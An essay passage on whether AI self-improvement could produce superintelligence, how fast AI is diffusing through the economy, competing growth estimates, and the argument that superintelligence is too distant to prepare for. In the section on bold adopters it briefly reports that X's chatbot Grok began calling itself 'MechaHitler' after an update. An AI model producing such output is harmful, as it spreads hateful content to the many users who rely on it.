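Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. An AI might then become brilliant at rewriting code but hardly any better at diplomacy. Such an AI would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

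### What AI already contributes to AI research

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. But more code isn't necessarily better code, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research employees, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

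Claude has improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The score depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

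Claude agents have also run a whole research project, on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model supervised by a weak one performs worse than it would if it had learned from correct answers, and the aim was to close that gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method also did not work as well on full-size models.

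Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

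These figures come from a company measuring its own product, and they stop in May 2026. Outsiders have few ways to check them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that ordinary benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. They want companies and outside organisations to track more direct measures, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to equipment rather than people.

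### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from the available figures. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. In the past, each doubling of efficiency required a doubling of research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of about 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

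Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI gave researchers little or no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. On these numbers the loop was not sustaining itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

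The result is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The calculation assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but the same paper includes an estimate that it grows tenfold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. Other corrections would make a self-sustaining loop less likely. The fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, and research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

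Tadepalli also finds that the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast efficiency improves. The simple growth model assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong researcher. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow research down. If AI can do more tasks but no more efficiently, the same computers have to cover more work.

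Each of these has a rate of return, which must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency progressed most slowly, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency progressed fastest.

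The model behind the 49 per cent figure covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs slow them down, so the figure is not a forecast. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is roughly right, the real chance of an explosion from software alone is much lower.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought start from AI that can do all AI research. Their model has four main inputs: how much such a system would initially speed up progress, the returns to further research, the amount of duplicated work, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. Those limits could make even a true explosion modest. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of its chips, no researcher, human or artificial, can do more than double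 it.

### Whether language models are the wrong starting point

Other critics think the self-improvement loop would start from the wrong technology. Today's leading systems are built around language models, which learn mostly by predicting text. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that enlarging these models won't be nearly enough, and that superintelligence is many key inventions away, if it is possible at all. He also argues that AI companies appeal to self-improvement to avoid saying what those inventions are. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has long argued that predicting text won't lead to human-level AI because it doesn't give a machine an adequate understanding of the physical world.

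Genewein and colleagues, researchers at one of the leading companies, accept part of this. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not reach even human-level general intelligence. For example, a model normally stops learning when its training ends, so it can't build up experience as an employee does. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to add some of the missing abilities to existing systems, but they don't rule out that others will require a completely new approach.

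They also take seriously the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can only recombine concepts that people already have. For example, a modern language model trained only on text from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. The hypothesis is consistent with AI having settled mathematical questions that no person had, since a new proof can combine old concepts. If the hypothesis is right, AI will have to form new concepts from observation and test them against the physical world, which will slow self-improvement to the pace of experimental science.

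But a language model could start the process by helping researchers find a system that becomes superintelligent, even if the model never does. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart.

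This is a good answer to Newport's charge that self-improvement is only a rhetorical device, because AI measurably does some of the work already, but it is weaker against the claim that superintelligence needs several ideas as important as the transformer. Faster experiments would let researchers test more ideas, but nobody knows how many they would have to test, or whether an AI that is good at fixing things would recognise the right ones.

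Even if no single model ever got far beyond human level, a company could run millions of copies. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and think a well-coordinated group of human-level AIs might qualify. The copies could work much faster than people and exchange far more information than human colleagues can. But they would tend to share the same blind spots. Human organisations get much of their strength from members who know different things, and it is still unclear whether copies of one model can match that.

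## How far and how fast the economy would change

A superintelligence would change the economy little until someone turned it into products and other people used them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the obstacles to economic change lie outside the technology, so they expect the change to take decades even if AI learns to improve itself. In AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

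The size of the change is separate from its speed. Economists' estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over a decade to an economy that doubles every few years.

### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages and argue that something slows each one. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

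| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | A model that does well in tests may be unreliable at work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

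The second stage explains why an AI that passes the bar exam doesn't replace a lawyer, since legal work differs from answering exam questions. The fourth stage usually takes the longest. When factories first got electricity, many owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

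Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a failed product is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. Epic, a medical records software company, built the tool and found it accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a likely reason. When researchers gave the tool only data from before patients were tested or treated, it did no better than a coin toss. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests, and those orders appear in the patient's record, so the tool may have been picking up the doctor's suspicion.

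This is good evidence about products but weaker evidence about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fear of such failures keeps hospitals from adopting complex models quickly, but many hospitals installed this one before outsiders found out how badly it worked. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) covers a better tool that came later, COMPOSER, which two emergency departments in San Diego switched on in December 2022. Researchers compared more than 6,000 admissions before and after, and found that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 60 lives a year. They did not assign patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

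Narayanan and Kapoor's broader evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Practice in these fields is far behind research, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason.

Slow adoption can also slow the earlier stages. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they could collect data on difficult roads only after they had done well on easier ones. Language models avoided this problem at first because they could learn from the enormous amount of text already on the internet. Narayanan thinks that source is now exhausted and that AI will therefore have to learn by doing, only as fast as people allow.

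### The boldest adopters

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander objects that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious institutions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In July 2025, for example, the social network X updated its chatbot Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

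Cautious institutions may also slow adoption less than they used to. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can get a language model's opinion by typing in a question. Alexander, who is himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He thinks general-purpose AI spreads quickly because people can use it much as a lawyer uses a paralegal, without redesigning anything.

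Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

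Bold adopters determine how fast an industry changes only where they can take work from cautious ones. If a software company halves its costs with AI, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. But a hospital in Ohio that adopts AI quickly puts very little pressure on a cautious one in Oregon, and an AI company with no medical licence can't open a hospital at all. Alexander's argument is therefore strong for software but weak for medicine, construction and most of government.

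Alexander has another argument that doesn't depend on competition. The scenario in *AI 2027* needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and know their own models better than anyone. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. The time people spend using AI is also a poor measure of its influence. An official could get a country's tariff rate from a chatbot in a single session. Alexander suspects that something like this happened in April 2025, though the government denies it.

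The laboratories matter most because the self-improvement loop would run there. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code, so the company went through all four stages in a couple of years. If the loop works, a superintelligence could exist while most dentists still book appointments by phone. Slow adoption elsewhere would then be evidence about economic growth, but hardly any about whether a superintelligence was coming.

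### Adoption in 2026

Figures on AI use vary so widely that each side can cite one that supports its view. According to the trade publication TechInformed, a Federal Reserve note compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of American firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and an estimated 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true because large firms employ many people and a firm can count as an adopter when only a few of its staff use AI.

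The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The February figures below come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), and the August figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Use of AI at work | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 50% | 53% |

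In August, 44 per cent of employees in the technology industry used AI every day. Outside technology, finance and professional services, no industry was above 17 per cent. This fits Alexander's picture of a few bold adopters far ahead of everyone else. But Gallup also found in May that 65 per cent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI thought it had made them more productive, while only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. Most of these people are doing the same job a little faster, like the factory owners who had only replaced the steam engine.

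The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, rather than workers, about AI use. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 3.7 per cent of businesses in September 2023 had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10 per cent had by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results to October 2026, when the share was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent among those with 20 to 49. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had not affected the size of their workforce, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and cuts.

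*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". A St. Louis Fed column of the same title reports that more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using it, but only 40 per cent have at least half.

Hours of use are a better guide to economic effects than numbers of users. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that workers used generative AI in 4.1 per cent of their working hours in late 2024 and 6.3 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the time it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of all working hours. At that rate, the saving would double about every four years and reach 10 per cent of working hours in the mid-2030s. That would be a large effect for one technology, but far from a transformation within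 a few years. The figures are workers' own estimates, and the projection holds only if better models don't speed up the trend.

The time savings are also very unequal. In a survey of 38,375 American adults, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 9 per cent of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. The average saving may rise a great deal if these workers are early adopters and others catch up, but it may not if their jobs suit AI better than most.

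Effects on profits are harder to find. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten of whom said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that only 37 per cent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

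So far, the wider economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But these figures are for tools that people have to learn to use, and a strong AGI would be more like a new employee. It could read the company's manuals, ask colleagues questions and adapt to the firm, so the firm would have less need to adapt to it. That would remove much of the delay from learning and integration. The AI would still need a licence to practise medicine, and it would still be unsettled who pays when it makes a mistake.

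Narayanan and Kapoor add that a faster worker may not produce more of what society wants. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, each lawyer is more productive but the dispute may take just as long to resolve. They think scientific research has a similar problem, because researchers compete intensely.

### A small gain: Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It concerns total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks and uses a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy as a whole saves 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. The calculation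 for AI is therefore

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving.

Acemoglu takes the first number, about 20 per cent, from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. The second, 23 per cent, comes from an MIT study of how much of the work that computer vision could do would be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two gives about 4.6 per cent of the economy. The third number is based on experiments in which AI tools cut labour costs by about 27 per cent on average. Wages are only a little over half of what a task costs, so the total saving is about 14 per cent. Multiplying all three numbers gives 0.66 per cent over ten years.

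Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. Most of the experiments involved tasks such as writing routine text, where good work is easy to tell from bad, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. The American economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, so AI's contribution over ten years would equal at most about six months of ordinary growth.

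The result depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. Only the first row uses Acemoglu's numbers.

| Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14% | about 0.66% |
| 20% | 100% | 14% | about 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

The rule is accurate only for small changes, so the last row is a rough guide. But even a 32 per cent gain, spread over ten years, would add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. If AI did most existing work at half the cost within a decade, Acemoglu's method would still give a growth rate that people have seen before.

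The 2026 surveys suggest that Acemoglu's inputs are too low. If AI already saves 2.2 per cent of working hours, and wages are about 60 per cent of costs, the saving is worth about 1.3 per cent of the economy, twice his total for the whole decade. People may have spent much of this time on longer breaks or work nobody needed, so that little of it turned into extra output. The executives who saw no effect on productivity are evidence for that, but they also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Their forecast is for output per worker, which is not quite the measure Acemoglu uses, but it is still far more optimistic than his.

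Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to more recent studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by about 1.5 per cent by 2035. Better inputs can thus double Acemoglu's estimate, but the projected gain is still small.

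The online critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's overall effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. His calculation covers existing tasks that become cheaper. It excludes the value of an AI discovering a new material or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because making existing tasks cheaper would not produce either one. For anyone who expects superintelligence, the largest omission is AI that speeds up research.

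### Growth that feeds itself

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) review the case for a far larger effect in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They use "explosive growth" to mean growth at roughly ten times the present rate, or about 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in just over two and a half. After ten years of compounding, the first is 22 per cent larger and the second is nearly 14 times as large.

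The argument starts from the claim that the supply of workers limits growth now. A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers won't sell twice as much bread. In a standard model of the economy, doubling capital while keeping the same workforce raises output by only about 26 per cent. Because the workforce can't be expanded as quickly as capital, each round of reinvestment adds less than the last, unless new ideas make everything more productive.

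If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, output could buy the workers too. Doubling the ovens and the artificial bakers would double the bread, and the extra income would pay for the next doubling. In the simplest version,

growth rate = *s* × *q* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *q* is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. At present a dollar of capital produces very roughly 33 cents a year. If people reinvest a quarter of that and 5 per cent of the capital wears out, growth is about 3 per cent. If each dollar of machines produced a dollar a year, people reinvested 40 per cent and a tenth of the machines wore out, growth would be 30 per cent.

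So artificial workers must not only be able to replace people but also be cheap compared with what they produce. This is plausible for office work. If $20,000 worth of chips could do the job of someone who earns $60,000, the chips would pay for themselves in four months, as long as electricity cost little and wages for that work didn't fall. Those wages would eventually fall, because millions of copies would be competing for the same work. Cheap artificial workers are less plausible in plumbing, where the machine needs a body that can crawl under a sink.

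Ideas could make growth accelerate further. Anyone can use a better solar panel design without using it up, so an economy with twice as many researchers and twice as many factories can more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that something similar seems to have happened in the distant past, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because their number would depend on how many chips the economy could produce.

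Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They think most are unlikely to be decisive. But they conclude only that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, and they warn against high confidence. Governments might restrict AI heavily, and power stations and chip factories take time to build even when labour is abundant.

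### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has developed the most important reply with several colleagues. Many kinds of production are limited by their weakest step. A brilliantly designed aircraft can't fly without a certified engine, and a perfect legal brief doesn't help until a judge reads it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

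When machines made farming much more productive, food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Farming is now about 1 per cent of the American economy, so another enormous improvement in farming would hardly raise GDP. If AI makes software or legal research almost free, their share of the economy could shrink in the same way, as spending shifts towards whatever AI still can't do.

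If tasks substitute poorly for one another, the economy faces the same kind of bottleneck as AI research. Unlimited free AI work in 2 per cent of the economy would then raise total output by only about 2 per cent. In half of the economy, it would double output, and in 90 per cent, it would increase output tenfold.

Weak links limit how high output can go, but these numbers don't support the usual conclusion that they also keep growth slow. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold, even if a tenth of the economy had not improved at all. Growth would be slow only if the automated share rose slowly or machines took a long time to become very productive at the tasks they take over.

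Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that history supports this slow path. They estimated how automation contributed to past American growth and used the results to project the future. Growth speeds up in their model because fast-improving machines take over tasks from slow-improving people. But by 2040 output is only about 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 about 19 per cent. The projection's weakness is that it takes the pace of automation from a period when no machine could learn a new job by itself.

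Weak links can also remain after AI becomes good enough to remove them. Narayanan's slides mention radiology, a profession that forecasters expect to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists outperform AI. Hospitals may want someone who is legally responsible, and patients may want to talk to a person. A superintelligence would by definition outperform people in virtually every intellectual field, so most of the remaining weak links would come from this kind of demand for human involvement or from physical limits such as energy and land.

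### What separates the estimates

So far, the economy has shown only early signs of either future. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small relative to the boom because much of the money goes on imported equipment. The gain is about 0.6 per cent if it includes spending by people made richer by rising share prices. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

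A sceptic can fairly point out that most of this gain comes from building AI, not from using it. Building railways also raised GDP, whether or not anyone later needed the lines. For growth to sustain itself, AI has to earn enough to pay for the next generation of machines. At present, much of the money comes from investors who expect AI to earn enough later.

The low and high estimates differ mainly in how much of the necessary work they assume AI can take over. Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens when AI can do nearly all of them. Both results could be right if the first describes the tools of the early 2020s and the second describes strong AGI. Only someone who expects strong AGI by 2035 has reason to expect explosive growth by then, and that person should reject Acemoglu's figure.

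People who expect strong AGI disagree mostly about the last few tasks left to automate. By the weak-links arithmetic, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the ceiling on output from ten times today's level to a hundred times. The ceiling disappears only when the last essential human task is automated, after which energy, materials and the law still limit growth.

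## The argument that superintelligence is too distant to matter now

Many people don't expect strong AGI by 2035, and some of them conclude that nobody needs to think about superintelligence yet. Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. Superintelligence is decades away.
2. People can deal later with a problem that is decades away.
3. Attention to it now is wasted, or even harmful, because it draws effort away from problems that already exist.

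Therefore, superintelligence is not an urgent problem.

A distant date alone doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant now. A 25-year-old won't need a pension for about forty years, but starting to save at 60 would be too late. The argument also doesn't claim that superintelligence would be safe, since someone could expect it to wipe out humanity and still leave the problem to the next generation.

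### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the most quoted version of this argument in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on them now.

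Ng also thought human-level AI was far off because AI learned less from each example than people do. Translation programs had by then processed more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. AI still learns less from each example than people do, as the AI Futures Project accepts in its reply about teenage drivers. But this has not stopped AI from catching up with top forecasters or settling open questions in mathematics, so the gap is weaker evidence that human-level AI is far off than it seemed at the time.

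Ng's remark combines the claim that superintelligence is distant with the claim that early work would be useless, and the second could be true even if the first is false. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he had nothing against committees to study the problem but did not want to be on one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the comparison with Mars is misleading. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. This is a fair correction, but effort doesn't show that success is near, since alchemists also worked hard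 at making gold and never succeeded.

### Etzioni's survey, ten years later

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts on how far away superintelligence was. In March 2016, the AAAI, a professional association, sent his one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with long records of important work. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 Fellows replied.

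| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that included 92.5 per cent of the answers. He presented the result in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

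The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, possibly catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures could equally have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

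The multiple-choice format also hid how uncertain the Fellows were. Someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer. When other researchers asked AI experts for probabilities in 2016, half the experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would exceed human level within ten years, according to *SSC Journal Club*, a commentary on that survey.

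Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk by data. He wrote of the remaining disagreements that "time will tell".

The ten-year window closed in March 2026, counting from the day the question went out, or in September 2026, counting from the publication of the results. No superintelligence exists, so the Fellows were right not to choose the earliest answer. But the researchers who had given it a 10 per cent chance were not necessarily wrong, because an event with that probability usually doesn't happen.

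The 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" could still be right, since their prediction fails only if superintelligence arrives before March 2041. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, more than 25 years after Etzioni's question. But the paper also reports that estimates have since fallen swiftly, and that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade. If superintelligence followed soon afterwards, it would arrive in the period that only six of the 80 Fellows chose.

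At least one of the Fellows' reasons has held up less well than the dates they gave. The journalist Mike Brown quoted one Fellow as saying that people could write single-purpose programs to compete with humans, but that the world isn't neatly divided into single problems. In 2026, a single model can write software, prove theorems and forecast elections, though it is not yet dependable at everything.

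Etzioni's horizon has moved closer too. In 2016, he considered anything more than 25 years away, or after 2041, too remote to foresee. That year is now less than 15 years away. Even if the Fellows' forecasts were perfect, the phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" could describe them only temporarily.

### When the work would have to start

Suppose astronomers discovered that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069. Russell thinks it would be absurd to wait until 2068 before doing anything, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build. When people should begin work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes, as well as on when the problem arrives:

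latest safe starting date = arrival date − preparation time.

If a defence took 30 years to build, work would have to start by 2039. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, but nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how long it would take to make it safe. A person who wants to be ready therefore has to consider the early dates as well as the most likely one.

Someone might think that superintelligence is as likely to arrive within 40 years as later, that it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 15, and that preparing for it takes 15 years. If they planned around only the 40-year estimate, they would subtract the 15 years of preparation and wait 25 years before starting. The table shows the risk of waiting that long.

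| Years before work starts | Years until work is finished | Chance that superintelligence arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 25 | 27% |
| 25 | 40 | 50% |

The figures of 18 and 27 per cent assume that the chances follow a smooth (lognormal) curve through the person's two original estimates. On these numbers, work begun today already has a 10 per cent chance of finishing too late, and each year of waiting increases that chance, even though the person's middle estimate is four decades away.

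People could wait to prepare until they saw signs that superintelligence was getting closer. But if preparation takes 15 years, the signs would have to appear, and people would have to believe them, at least 15 years ahead. Dafoe and Russell describe a case where the warning came late. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If governments had started a 15-year project to prepare that day, it would have finished in 1948, three years after the first atomic bomb exploded.

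Dafoe and Russell chose a technology that arrived surprisingly quickly, but AI has often progressed more slowly than predicted. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. If governments had believed him and prepared for it throughout the 1970s, they would have spent a great deal of money on a machine that nobody was close to building.

### The case for waiting

People who work on the problem later will know more about the machines. A researcher who tried to make superintelligence safe in 2015 had to guess what kind of system it would be, and few would have guessed that the leading systems of 2026 would be built around language models. Someone who guessed wrong could have spent years on a design that nobody used.

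Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe a future in which AI is much more advanced than it is now, but decline to guess what comes after it. They think people living in that future will be better able to prepare for the next stage. They compare this to the start of the industrial revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

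Later researchers will also have better tools. In the AI safety experiment described earlier, Claude agents did far better than the human researchers. If AI keeps getting better at such research, by 2035 it may do in an afternoon what would take people a year now. But an AI able to do excellent safety research could probably also do excellent research on making AI more powerful, so the help might arrive only shortly before the danger. People also had to set up that experiment, and such groundwork can take years.

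These are good reasons to postpone work that depends on the details of the machines. They don't apply to work that takes a long time whatever the machines are like, such as training experts or setting up a government office that can test AI systems. In the April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments will need years to build the capacity to regulate very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists. They want governments to collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers and learn to test new models, but to avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the companies would face little burden.

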